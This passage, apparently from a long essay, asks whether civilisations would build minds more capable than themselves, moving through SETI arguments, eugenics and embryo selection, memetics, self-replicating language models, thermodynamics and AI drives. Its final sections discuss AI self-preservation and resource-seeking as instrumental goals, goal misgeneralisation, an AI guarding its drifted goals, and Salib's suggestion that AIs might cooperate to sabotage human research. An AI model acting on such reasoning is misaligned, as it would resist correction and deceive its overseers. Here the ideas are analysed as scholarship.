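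He gets the timescale from human history. According to Live Science, he dates the invention of radio to about 1900 and of the computer to 1945. Gizmodo quotes him as expecting any civilisation with radio to have computers within fifty years and AI probably fifty to a hundred years after that. On these figures, a biological species would develop AI only 100 to 150 years after radio.

The argument doesn't depend on precise numbers, because an interval of 15,000 years instead of 150 would still be a very small part of a billion. The human half of the timetable has also held up reasonably well so far. Fifty to a hundred years after 1945 is 1995 to 2045, and by late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century. But Shostak's figures measure how quickly a species takes the step if it takes it at all. They don't measure what share of species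 stop at computers, and a few stable, long-lived species with radio and no AI would be enough to give searchers some long-lived targets.

In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the astronomer Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio argue that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of organic brains, and that humans may already be close to the limit. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of the energy the body uses at rest, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. A computer can fill a warehouse and have its own power station. Rees and Livio think machines may overtake people within one or two centuries and could then last for billions of years, which would make human-like organic intelligence "just a brief phase".

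This is a good reason to think that minds better than ours are physically possible. Computers also have limits, such as energy and heat, but these are much less tight. This argument therefore supports the condition that general minds can be built to be more capable than their builders, but it has little bearing on whether the builders will want them. Rees and Livio extend their forecast to other planets only on the assumption that alien intelligence has evolved in a similar way, which is the point in dispute.

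They also disagree with Dick about what happens afterwards. Dick expects machines to seek more knowledge and intelligence indefinitely. Rees and Livio suggest that machine civilisations need not be aggressive or expansionist, and might lead quiet, contemplative lives, because machines would not evolve by natural selection. If they are right that a mind without competitors can be content with what it has, a biological civilisation without competitors might also be content not to build machine minds at all.

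### Most minds, or most civilisations?

Dick calculates that only about one civilisation in a million is biological by comparing a biological phase of around a thousand years with the billion years that intelligence has had to develop. He assumes that every surviving civilisation changes from biological to machine intelligence, but machines could dominate the universe almost as thoroughly if hardly any did.

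Suppose there are 100 technological civilisations. One builds machine successors that last a billion years, and the other 99 die out after a thousand years without building any. The machines then account for 1,000,000,000 civilisation-years, or 99.99% of the total, and the 99 account for 99,000. On Dick's timetable, the 99 had enough time to build successors too. Building more capable minds would therefore be rare among civilisations, even though machines accounted for almost all the civilisation-years.

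If the 99 also last a billion years each, the machines' share falls to 1%. The table gives the share for other combinations, all with successors that last a billion years.

| Civilisations that don't build last | Machine share if 1% build | If 50% build | If 95% build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 million years | 91% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 100 million years | 9% | 91% | 99.5% |
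| 1 billion years | 1% | 50% | 95% |

In the top row, the share of civilisations that build makes almost no difference. So even if we learned that nearly all the minds in the galaxy were machines, we could not infer that nearly all civilisations had built them unless we also knew how long the others lasted. Shostak has bet dozens of astronomers a coffee that any alien signal we pick up will come from artificial life. In the top row, he would almost certainly win even if only one civilisation in a hundred had built machine minds.

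Dick's own discussion suggests that biological civilisations need not die young. He allows that a civilisation's lifetime could approach billions of years if its people overcame natural catastrophes or moved part of it into space, and this does not depend on their being machines. Biological bodies do cope badly with space, which might shorten the lives of civilisations that keep them, but nobody knows by how much.

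### One history read as a ladder

In 1698 the Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens inferred from dark spots on Jupiter that the planet had astronomers. He took the spots for clouds, which meant there was rain, and therefore plants, then animals, then creatures with reason, who must have houses and farms and eventually geometry, telescopes and writing. In *Ten Thousand Revolutions* (2006), the anthropologist Kathryn Denning recounts this chain as an early example of a habit that persists among scientists who look for alien intelligence. She complains that people extrapolate from human history without knowing where to stop. Shostak's chain from radio to computers to AI is much shorter than Huygens's, but it has the same form, in that each step seems natural because it happened on Earth.

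Denning's main evidence is that people with the same brains have lived in very different ways. Durable technology flourished only tens of thousands of years after modern humans appeared, probably in response to a worsening climate and changing social patterns. Many groups never followed that path, and some lived well by hunting and gathering until outsiders forced them to change. She concludes that there has been "no uniform endogenous trend towards greater technological complexity" across all human cultures.

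Denning applies this to a puzzle raised by the physicist Paul Davies. Aboriginal Australians were almost completely isolated for 40,000 years, yet with schooling they are as good at mathematics as Europeans. Davies wondered how evolution could have produced an ability with no apparent use. Denning sees no mystery, since people were using the same general abilities for other things. In her view, biological capabilities make cultural activities possible but don't determine them. If so, a species could have the abilities needed to build more capable minds, yet use those abilities for other things for a very long time.

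Denning also warns about graphs that show the great events of history coming faster and faster. People tend to be more interested in recent events and divide them more finely, so recent centuries get more points, which accounts for part of the apparent acceleration. Her criticism weakens any argument that treats such a curve as a law, though the choice of points can hardly account for all of the technical change since 1900.

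In a chapter for Dick and Lupisella's *Cosmos and Culture* (2009), she adds that writers on alien intelligence tend to merge all human experience into one story, while most social scientists see many separate lines of development. Scholars in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England and America told this kind of single story when they ranked societies in stages, such as savagery, barbarism and civilisation, and the ranking helped to justify the rule of "civilised" peoples over others. This history is a reason to be suspicious when people find that their own society has reached the most advanced stage so far, though it doesn't make a theory of stages false.

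The anthropologist John Traphagan has a related concern about evidence. In NASA's *Archaeology Anthropology and Interstellar Communication* (2015), he describes how the US government asked the anthropologist Ruth Benedict to explain Japanese behaviour during the Second World War. She couldn't visit Japan, so she interviewed Americans of Japanese descent whom the government had locked up in camps. Her book shaped Western scholarship on Japan for decades, and Traphagan argues that it partly reflected theories she already held. People who write about the motives of alien civilisations have even less evidence than Benedict did, because they have no one to interview.

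Traphagan also rejects the idea that a culture has a single set of beliefs. People who supposedly share a culture argue about its customs and keep reinventing them. This counts against Dick's habit of asking what "any society" would do, but it also partly supports him. If every society contains people with many different aims, it is more likely that a few of them will want to build a more capable mind. The Intelligence Principle could hold if only a small group acts on it and the majority doesn't care enough to interfere.

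George Basalla, a historian of technology, made the anthropologists' point more sharply in 2006, writing that alien societies, if they exist, "are not simply million-year-old versions" of our industrial civilisation. The Space Review's *Civilized Life in the Universe*, which quotes him, points out that he makes a similar mistake. He doubts that alien civilisations last long because civilisations become too complex and collapse, and his evidence for this is the history of civilisations on Earth. Denning also has reservations about Basalla. She thinks the scientists' approach is different rather than simply wrong, and she values their sense of scale.

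In *Civilized Life in the Universe*, a review of the same book, Dick (2007) agrees with Basalla that inventors elsewhere could take quite different paths from ours, and that an alien society might never build a radio telescope. But he denies that our tendency to see aliens in our own image is a reason to stop looking for them. This is a fair defence of the search, but it gives much less support to the Intelligence Principle, which is a claim about what the searchers would find.

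A better reply for defenders of the principle is that the anthropologists' examples are nearly all of societies without electronics, while the claim at issue covers only societies that have them. Hunters who had no use for a plough don't show that people with computers would have no use for better ones. But all the societies on Earth with computers belong to one network that shares science, trade and engineers, so they can't serve as independent cases for either side.

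In *Extraterrestrial artificial intelligences and humanity's cosmic future* (2015), the philosopher Tomislav Miletić defends the principle on the basis of survival. He argues that every planet faces disasters, so every intelligent species will try to spread beyond its own, and that it will send intelligent machines because space is deadly to bodies like ours. Miletić considers it safe to say that all alien cultures will seek resources and growth in intelligence, but he also says that nobody can predict whether one would reject a postbiological future for religious or philosophical reasons. It is hard to hold both views with much confidence. A probe that explores other planets must also be tough and able to repair itself, but it could do the job without being better than its makers at most kinds of mental work.

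Dick discusses moral resistance, citing the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who wants governments to regulate biotechnology to preserve human nature. He grants that a dispute over replacing the human species would be far greater than the abortion controversy in the United States. But he expects such objections to lose their force over the long term, noting that nobody a thousand years ago could have foreseen spaceflight or genetic engineering. Moral change over a thousand years is also hard to foresee, however, and it has sometimes added restrictions. Most societies in the year 1000 permitted slavery, which was profitable for slaveholders, and today every country forbids it, at least in law.

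### Raising intelligence by breeding and genetics

Dick lists genetic engineering among the ways a society could raise its intelligence, although he thinks the structure of the human brain limits how far it could go. The principle can therefore be tested on an example he chose himself. People have been trying to breed more intelligent people for over a century.

The early history of eugenics fits the principle. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, and governments took up the idea with enthusiasm. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, many of whom officials had labelled "feeble-minded", and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000. Nazi crimes then discredited eugenics, though some democracies kept their sterilisation laws into the 1970s. Milder schemes have also failed. In 1984 Singapore gave the children of some graduate mothers priority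 in school admissions to encourage educated women to have more children, but it dropped the scheme the following year after a public outcry.

Governments have been just as wary of editing the genes of embryos. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed the policies of 106 countries in 2020 and found that 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions, and none explicitly allowed it. Some investors expect this to change. An American start-up called Preventive announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million for research on editing embryos to prevent disease.

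These bans are only moderate evidence against the principle, because nobody yet knows how to edit an embryo to make a more intelligent person. Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, and nearly all have tiny effects.

Embryo selection is on offer. A couple using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually has several embryos to choose from. A company reads DNA from a few cells of each, adds up the estimated effects of a very large number of variants, and ranks the embryos by the total, known as a polygenic score. The expected gain in IQ over choosing at random is roughly

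$$\text{gain} \approx 15 \times r \times \frac{E_n}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, *r* is the correlation between the score and actual IQ, and *Eₙ* is how far the best of *n* embryos stands above the average, in standard deviations. Dividing by √2 allows for the fact that siblings differ less in their genes than strangers do. For ten embryos, *Eₙ* is about 1.54. A correlation of 0.2 then gives a gain of about 3 points, and a correlation of 0.4 gives between 6 and 7. Much of the dispute about whether the method is worth the money is a dispute about *r*. In 2019 the geneticist Shai Carmi and colleagues put the average gain at about 2.5 points, while Heliospect, an American company, told prospective customers in 2024 that they could expect more than six.

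Companies began selling embryo ranking openly in 2025. Nucleus Genomics offered a service that included predicted IQ for $5,999, and Herasight launched a more elaborate one at up to $50,000. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics had said in 2024 that polygenic testing of embryos was not ready for clinical use, but no federal law prevented the sales. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions approved by the regulator. *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that some British couples had got around this restriction by obtaining their embryos' genetic data and sending it to Herasight for ranking. In January 2026 *MIT Technology Review* put embryo scoring on its annual list of breakthrough technologies.

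Some people want to use genetic technology to enhance their children, but demand is far from universal. In a survey published by Michelle Meyer and colleagues in 2023, 38% of Americans said they were more likely than not to use embryo selection to improve a child's chance of getting into a top college, if they were already having IVF and the service was free. For gene editing the figure was 28%.

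Societies that could have raised intelligence have held back for decades, mostly for moral reasons. This history refutes the Intelligence Principle if the principle means that societies raise intelligence as soon as they can. The history is too short to refute the weaker claim that they eventually do so, and the British couples are an early sign of how people get around a ban in one country when another country allows the trade.

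Dick could also say that refusing has carried little risk so far. If embryo selection gave one child in a hundred an extra six IQ points, the generation's average would rise by 0.06 of a point, and those children would not start work for twenty years or more. A country that bans embryo selection gives up almost nothing. A more capable machine could start work the day its makers finished it, and they could run many copies, so a country that refused to build one might give up a great deal within a year. People's willingness to forgo slightly cleverer children is therefore weak evidence that they would forgo much cleverer machines.

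## Does self-copying information push towards thinking machines?

Dick's Intelligence Principle assumes that societies want more intelligence, but the record on genetic enhancement suggests that many are willing to forgo it. Susan Blackmore's version of the argument, in *Dangerous Memes; or, What the Pandorans let loose* (2010), does not depend on what anyone wants. She argues that thinking machines could come about much as eyes and wings did, through the copying of information that has no aims.

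### Three levels of copying

A *replicator* is information that something copies, with variation and selection. Genes are the standard example. The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the term in 1976, and it is slightly misleading because a gene relies on a cell's machinery to copy it. Evolution needs copying, differences among the copies, and too little room for all of them to survive. The versions that spread best then become common, whether or not they benefit anyone, and without anyone having to plan or notice it. If one version of a joke reaches 10% more new listeners than another at every round of retelling, after 50 rounds it has about 117 times as many tellers (1.1⁵⁰).

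Blackmore counts three levels on Earth. At the first, cells copy genes, which carry instructions for building bodies. The second began when early humans became good at imitation. They copied songs, skills and ways of lighting a fire, and Dawkins called anything copied this way a *meme*. Songbirds, whales and chimpanzees also copy each other, but Blackmore thinks only humans do it well enough for culture to keep building on itself. She calls any species that takes this step "Pandoran", after Pandora's box, because it can't undo what it has started.

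The third level begins when human-made machines take over the copying, varying and selecting. Writing made memes last longer, and printing made the copies more accurate and much more numerous, but people still chose what to write and print. In *Temes*, Blackmore defines a *teme* as "information copied, varied and selected by machine" (she later tried the name "treme"). Search engines were her main early example, since software decides which pages appear. Each new level starts when a product of the old replicator becomes the copying machinery for a new one.

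Methods of copying also tend to improve. If Frances learns to make a fig pudding by watching Frederick, she may copy his mistakes, but she can avoid them if he gives her the recipe. Cells have worked from recipes for billions of years, and we now do something similar when we build cars in factories and copy music as digital files. Blackmore expects better copying systems to displace worse ones without anyone intending it.

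### Why intelligence comes second

Blackmore reverses Dick's principle, calling intelligence "a product of replicator power, not its precursor". She argues that once early humans could imitate, the best imitators had an advantage, so genes for larger brains spread despite the energy they use and the deaths they cause in childbirth. She calls this process memetic drive. If something similar happened at the third level, machines would become more intelligent because intelligence helped information spread among them. A society that was indifferent to AI, or even disliked it, could still end up with it by buying faster phones and bigger servers for other reasons.

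Other researchers explain our large brains by toolmaking, language or life in bigger groups. These explanations are hard to distinguish from Blackmore's using fossils, because under all of them people who learned well from others would have had an advantage.

### An equation without intelligence

As an alternative to the Drake equation, Blackmore offers one that leaves out intelligence:

$$N = n \times f_{R1} \times f_{R2} \times f_{R3} \times L$$

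Here *N* is the number of intelligent civilisations in the galaxy that could communicate with us, and *n* is the number of planets. $f_{R1}$ is the fraction of planets on which a first replicator survives, $f_{R2}$ is the fraction of those planets on which a second survives, and $f_{R3}$ is the fraction of planets with a second replicator on which a third survives. *L* is the fraction of a planet's life, not the number of years, for which the third replicator persists.

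The claim that nearly all technological civilisations build more capable minds requires a high $f_{R3}$, at least among cultures that already have electronics. Suppose that 1,000 planets have a second replicator, ten of them reach electronics and radio, and all ten get a third replicator. The overall $f_{R3}$ is 1%, but among the planets with electronics it is 100%, and the claim depends on that second figure. Blackmore estimates neither figure, writing that "we have no idea how to assess the values" in her equation. Her theory doesn't require either to be high, and she thinks a species and its memes might settle into a stable partnership that lasts indefinitely without a third replicator.

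Her account partly favours the claim, because she thinks a planet is unlikely to send out detectable signals until its culture is well on the way to a third replicator. A society with radio already has machines that copy information but still lacks machines that vary and select it. However, $f_{R3}$ counts replicators, not minds, and several of the outcomes she lists for a planet with a third replicator don't require a more capable mind.

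| Outcome | What survives |
|---|---|
| The third replicator destroys everything, including itself | Nothing |
| It kills the Pandoran species and its culture | Other life, which may start again |
| It outlasts all life | Self-maintaining machines |
| All three replicators coexist | Genes, memes and temes |
| The machines merge with the Pandoran species | Genes, and a mixture of memes and temes |
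| A fourth replicator emerges, perhaps whole cultures that copy themselves to other planets | Unknown |

Only the machines that outlast all life are clearly successors, and even they might be no more intelligent than plants. Nuclear war or a ruined climate could cause either of the first two outcomes before anyone had built a more capable mind. Blackmore thinks the second is more likely on Earth than the first, because bacteria and insects are so hard to kill.

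### Do people copy ideas or rebuild them?

Many people who study cultural evolution deny that culture consists of replicators. The anthropologist Dan Sperber objects that people often rebuild an idea instead of copying it. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a lecturer who misspells a word. A student taking notes writes it correctly because she already knows the spelling. Similarly, a child can imitate the sound of the word "dog", but she has to work out for herself that it covers more than terriers and doesn't cover cats.

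Ideas can therefore stay the same for generations without accurate copying. Sperber, who made the objection in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), imagined a chain of people who each draw a figure from memory after seeing only the previous person's drawing. A five-pointed star should survive, because everyone recognises it and draws the star they already know, while a meaningless scribble should soon change beyond recognition. Scott-Phillips (2017) tested one of Sperber's thought experiments in *A simple (experimental) demonstration that cultural evolution is not replicative, but reconstructive*, and concluded that ordinary cultural transmission works by rebuilding. If ideas drift towards whatever a species finds easy to rebuild, then the direction of a culture on another planet depends on its species' psychology, which could be very unlike ours.

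Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who model cultural evolution mathematically, also insist that "cultural variants are not replicators", but they think culture can evolve without replicators. Gabora (2011) reports in *Five Clarifications about Cultural Evolution* that they and Joseph Henrich consider replicators sufficient but not necessary for natural selection. People can make up for inaccurate copying by averaging over several examples, or by all preferring to copy the same ones. Richerson and Boyd also see culture as an adaptation that persists because, on the whole, it helps people to survive and have children. They accept that some harmful ideas spread, since checking every idea takes time and effort. On their view, a technology could escape its makers' control, but we shouldn't expect this by default.

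Gabora goes further and denies that natural selection explains culture at all. Darwin's theory works because organisms don't pass on changes their bodies acquire during life, so a rat that loses its tail still has pups with tails. But people pass on an idea with the changes they have made to it.

Blackmore (2024), in *Gene and Meme*, replies that Dawkins never meant memes to resemble genes closely. Printed text is copied very accurately, but gestures aren't. She would expect this unevenness from a replicator that is at most a few million years old, since genes have had about four billion years to improve. She also thinks objections like Gabora's assume a division between a meme and its product, and that gossip, for example, has no such division.

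This defends the word "meme" better than it defends the argument. If something as changeable as gossip counts as a replicator, every culture has replicators. But small advantages add up only when copying is accurate enough to preserve them. The better joke wins by 117 to 1 only if it is still recognisably the same after 50 retellings.

The philosopher John Wilkins, a former enthusiast for memes, thinks the idea overstates the role of information. In *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (Evolving Thoughts, 2009), he recalls a test tube of pure DNA, a smoky white goo that did nothing. DNA needs a cell and an environment before anything happens, so he thinks the thing that evolves is the whole system. For computers, that system includes chip factories, power stations and the people who run them, who have wants of their own.

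Memetics has also produced little research. Its main journal stopped publishing in 2005, and Blackmore concedes in her chapter that there is "no thriving science of memetics". She has since pointed to a study of the European witch trials, which killed an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 people. In the 2018 study, Steije Hofhuis and Maarten Boudry looked for anyone who had benefited from the trials in the German city of Trier and found nobody. The trials were expensive, the persecutors made no money and whole communities suffered. Hofhuis and Boudry concluded that beliefs about witches had evolved in ways that helped the beliefs spread while harming everyone. If they are right, a cultural practice can grow without benefiting anyone. But people eventually stopped holding witch trials, so the example doesn't show that such a practice is unstoppable.

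### Copying without thinking

Sperber's objection hardly applies to digital files, because a computer copies them exactly. In this respect temes are much better replicators than memes. But a printing press also copies information on a vast scale without understanding any of it. In Programmable Mutter's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Henry Farrell recounts an argument he made with three colleagues that even language models are cultural technologies and not intelligent agents. This description fits agents that pursue a proof for days less well than it fits a model that summarises documents.

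*The Next Replicator* (Blackmore, 2015) argues that memes, as replicators, redesigned human brains, and that the next replicator is now making thinking machines of its own in the same way. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes an experiment in which very small language models each wrote out a short program, which then built and trained a new model that wrote out the program in turn. Errors in writing the program served as mutations. In a population of 100 models competing for computing time, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations. So language models can be replicators, and selection can make their copying more accurate.

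Copying did improve, though. In a separate line that Hintze selected for copying accurately with few resources, the resources needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold. The models lost their attention layer, which language models use to relate pieces of text to one another, because they could copy themselves without it. Another line began with 100 facts that were useless for copying, and after 300 steps the model could answer only 84 of the questions about them. The models became good at something other than copying only when Hintze selected them for it. In a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones, one line reached a perfect score in 107 steps.

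Bacteria have been copying themselves for more than three billion years, and most of their descendants are still bacteria. Replication favours intelligence only where intelligence helps the replicator get copied. At present it helps AI systems get copied largely because people want clever ones and spend money on them. Blackmore's argument in *Memes, tremes and the future of consciousness* (2014) was supposed to do without such human motives. Blackmore predicted that the future of AI lay with a third replicator beyond our control, not with clever humans designing better machines. So far AI has owed a great deal to designers. DeepMind and OpenAI both set out to build general AI and said so publicly.

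Even so, AI has come closer to meeting Blackmore's three conditions. In one common training method, a model writes many answers to a problem, a program or another model marks them, and developers train the next version on the answers that pass. The answers vary because the model picks its words partly at random. The marking selects among them, and the training copies something of the selected answers into the new model. By her short definition, the selected text is arguably a teme. These systems don't yet meet her stricter test, that machines do all this without us, because people still choose the problems, design the marking and pay for the electricity. In 2014 she did not know whether any information was evolving without human involvement, and she suspected that we would notice it only by the energy and computing power it used.

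Training on a model's output is also a poor way of copying the model. Hintze trained a new model from scratch on text generated by Qwen3-0.6B, a small commercial language model. After about 2 billion tokens (short pieces of text), the new model beat random guessing on standard tests by only about a third as much as the original did. It did worst on text unlike what the original tended to produce, which resembles what happened to Sperber's scribble.

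Copying a model's file takes little computing and produces an exact copy, which leaves selection no differences to act on. When Hintze used programs that made small random changes to the models they copied, 12 populations evolved a version that switched the changes off, and their evolution stopped. Hintze concludes that large, capable models are not on this path for now, though a model that copied its file and then trained the copy further might avoid this problem.

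### Does the universe itself tend towards minds?

Some writers attribute the push towards thinking machines to nature as a whole. The best known is Ray Kurzweil, who proposed the law of accelerating returns. As Fisher and Severini explain it, each technology grows slowly, then quickly, and then levels off in an S-shaped curve. Before progress can stall, a new technology with a steeper curve takes over, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Kurzweil traces the pattern from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang through life, brains and tools. He extends it to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s, after which intelligence spreads from Earth and fills the universe.

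The historian Henry Adams had proposed a similar law in 1904. He noticed that the power people got from coal was doubling about every ten years, and later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. If the doubling had continued, power from coal would have grown about 4,000-fold between 1900 and 2020. But the world mined only about ten times as much coal in 2020 as in 1900, and better engines and power stations account for only a small part of the difference.

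Kurzweil could answer that coal was a single S-curve and that computing has since taken over. But we can always find an exponential curve after the event if we may switch to whatever is growing fastest. The law also depends on the assumption that a next technology exists and that somebody will build it, which is most of what a sceptic would question. And a law of the universe should hold in more than one place. Jupiter's matter is as old as Earth's, yet as far as anyone knows it has produced no life.

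Effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, appeal to thermodynamics instead. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who helped found the movement in 2022 under the name Beff Jezos, wrote of following the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations that capture ever more energy. He and his allies cite the work of the physicist Jeremy England for support.

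In 2013 England worked out the least heat that anything must give off when it copies itself. In simplified form, his result is

$$\frac{\Delta q}{k_B T} + \Delta s \ge \ln\frac{g}{\delta}$$

where Δ*q* is the heat released per copy, *T* is the temperature, *k*B is Boltzmann's constant (which converts temperature into energy), and Δ*s* is the change in the system's own disorder. On the right, *g* is the rate at which copies form and *δ* is the rate at which a copy turns back into its ingredients. Take a molecule of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, that copies itself in an hour and takes four years to fall apart. Four years is about 35,000 hours, so the right-hand side is ln 35,000, or about 10.5. For a DNA-like molecule that copies itself just as fast but lasts 30 million years, it is about 26. Making durable copies quickly therefore has a higher minimum cost.

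The formula gives the minimum heat that copying must release, but it doesn't predict that any copying will happen. It also gives no reason to expect brains. England estimated that a dividing *E. coli* bacterium gives off less than six times this minimum, so an organism with no nervous system can be fairly close to the limit.

His later idea, dissipative adaptation, is closer to what the accelerationists need. When an outside source such as light keeps pushing a group of particles around, the particles sometimes absorb a burst of energy, move into a new arrangement and lose the energy as heat, which makes them unlikely to go back. Over time they may settle into arrangements that look well suited to absorbing energy from that source. England and his colleagues have found this in some computer simulations of chemical reactions, under particular conditions, but matter does not as a general rule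 tend to use as much energy as possible. In 2021 Pavel Chvykov, England and colleagues described small robots with flapping arms that settled into the orderly patterns their own motion disturbed least.

An arrangement of particles that absorbs light well is also very far from being a mind. A kettle turns about a hundred times as much power into heat as a human brain does. Accelerationists can reply that brains produce more heat indirectly, because a civilisation burns fuel that would otherwise stay in the ground. But humanity uses about 20 terawatts, while Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and would turn nearly all of it into heat even if nobody lived here.

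A far more advanced civilisation might surround its star with machines and use most of its light, but an arrangement isn't likely to come about just because it would release more energy. The hydrogen in seawater would release an enormous amount of energy if it fused into helium, yet it has stayed in the oceans for about four billion years because there is no easy route to fusion. England's equations concern how likely matter is to get from one arrangement to another. Nobody has calculated this for the route from radio to AI, which depends on people's decisions.

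## Would a rational mind want to build one more capable than itself?

Unlike copying and heat flow, building computers requires a motive. According to one well-known argument, almost any agent has a reason to seek greater intelligence, whatever it wants. AI researchers developed this argument to predict how machines would behave, but if it is right, it should also apply to the biological species that would have to build the first mind more capable than its own.

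### Why almost any goal favours intelligence

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture on his paper "The Basic AI Drives", the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argues that nearly every sufficiently powerful system will try to improve itself. A robot whose only goal is to play chess, for example, will play better in every later game if it changes its software to learn faster. A robot whose goal is to cure diseases would benefit in the same way. Omohundro thinks it hopeless to forbid self-improvement, because the system would treat the ban as another problem to solve. A robot with a built-in revulsion to altering its own code might build another agent to do the altered thinking for it.

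The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalised the idea in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, including survival, resources, better technology and better thinking, a thesis he called *instrumental convergence*. Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people, for example, file their tax returns without any urge to, because doing so helps them with almost everything else they want.

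Bostrom is also more cautious about how much intelligence an agent would want. Thinking takes time and energy, and an agent with reliable expert advisers may need little intelligence of its own. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. Bostrom expects greater intelligence to be enormously valuable in one case, when an agent has open-ended goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it likes.

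He also lists reasons a power with no serious rivals might leave a technology undeveloped. It might have no use for the technology, find it too expensive, have values that rule it out, or have made a binding commitment not to develop it. It might also fear for its own stability. For example, a world government might avoid inventions that would help rebels. A united planet could have any of these reasons, especially the fear of instability, for not building more capable minds.

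### The one-third threshold

An agent can have a reason to become more capable without having a reason to create a separate agent that is more capable. If a woman learns statistics, her new skill serves the aims she already has, but if she builds a mind that is better at statistics than she is, it will serve whatever aims the building process gave it. Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so she can't count on the mind's intelligence to make it share her aims.

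Suppose an agent expects 100 units of whatever it values if it builds nothing. A successor that shares its goals would produce 300 units, and one that doesn't would produce none. If *p* is the chance that the successor shares its goals, building yields 300*p* units on average, which exceeds 100 only if *p* is more than one third. In general, building pays when

$$p > \frac{N - B}{G - B}$$

where *N* is the value of not building, *G* the value of a successor with shared goals, and *B* the value of one without them.

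| Situation | *N* | *G* | *B* | Building pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 300 | 0 | 33% |
| A good successor would achieve far more | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 10% |
| The makers expect to do badly without one | 20 | 300 | 0 | 7% |
| The successor's goals would partly overlap with theirs | 100 | 300 | 60 | 17% |
| Safe tools already provide most of the benefit | 200 | 300 | 0 | 67% |
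| A bad successor would do active harm | 100 | 300 | −200 | 60% |

A dying civilisation therefore has much more reason to gamble than a comfortable one. A rival who might build first also lowers *N*. Narrow tools give a civilisation less reason to gamble. If they can cure most diseases and run the power stations, a more capable mind would add less, and its makers would have more to lose.

The units in the table measure how much the agent values an outcome, which need not be proportional to how much it gets. People who already live well might value three times the wealth only twice as much. The threshold in the starting case would then rise from a third to a half.

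Even when the chance of shared goals passes the threshold, waiting may be better than building now. With a 40% chance, building yields 120 units on average, slightly better than 100. But if fifty years of research would raise the chance to 80%, building later would yield an average of 240, so the agent should wait unless the delay would reduce that by more than half. A patient civilisation might wait a very long time and still build in the end.

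Much therefore depends on whether makers can ever become confident that a more capable mind shares their goals. Part of this alignment problem may be the same everywhere, like a problem in mathematics. If it has a good solution, patient civilisations on many planets could find it and build such minds. If it has none, rational makers on all those planets would have the same reason to refuse, except where a bad successor would do them little harm.

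This assumes that each civilisation decides as a single careful agent. If ten groups could each build a more capable mind, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging the odds good enough, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The groups may also want different things, so a successor worth 300 to one could be worth nothing to the others.

### Would an AI take the same gamble?

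Omohundro saw part of this difficulty. He warned that if a system's goals shifted slightly while it was improving itself, it might act badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its future. He expected it to study itself closely and then go ahead. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that it would more likely hold back, for the same reasons that people have to fear AI. (He uses words like "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.)

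Salib imagines an AI that makes paperclips and considers building a better one. It could copy its own objective into the new system. But if each system earns credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, the first AI would have built a stronger competitor for the same steel. It could instead tie both systems to a shared score. Even then, the new system might learn to value something that merely correlated with a high score during training.

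Researchers saw this happen in an experiment that Salib describes. An AI learned to open chests with keys in a setting where chests always outnumbered keys, so it helped to collect every key. When the researchers moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Similarly, the paperclip AI might have come to value bending metal, while its successor might find casting faster and come to value that instead. The shared score would go up, but the first AI would consider its metal wasted.

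Exact copies would avoid some of this risk, though copies of an AI that wants to bend as much metal as possible *itself* would again compete with it. Faster hardware looks safer still. An AI could also try to change itself in small steps and undo them if its goals began to drift. Salib replied in a shorter version of the paper that once its goals had drifted, the AI would not want to undo the changes, because it would want to protect its new goals.

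Whether an AI hesitates to build a more capable one depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising the danger, improving AI, and making sure an improved AI shares its goals. Salib expects them to arrive in that order because most people can understand the danger, few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off around human ability, at least if the decision is left to the AIs. They might even work together to sabotage human research.

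AI systems that don't want to build more capable ones may not be able to prevent it. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively* points out that once AI systems can improve AI, their makers will have them do it. Caution also has little effect if only some systems are cautious, since those that care least about keeping their present goals would go ahead first.

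Salib's reasoning applies equally to biological makers, but humans have not behaved as it would predict. People have understood the danger since at least Butler's 1863 essay, yet they have kept making AI more capable without solving alignment. Salib attributes this to competition, and thinks AIs might cooperate better than people do.

An agent that was certain its successor shared its goals might build it and even sacrifice itself for it. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goals, where the weaker one may decide to destroy itself so that the stronger can take control. Few people would do the same, because they usually value their own survival for its own sake and not only for what it lets them achieve.

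### Trusting a stronger reasoner

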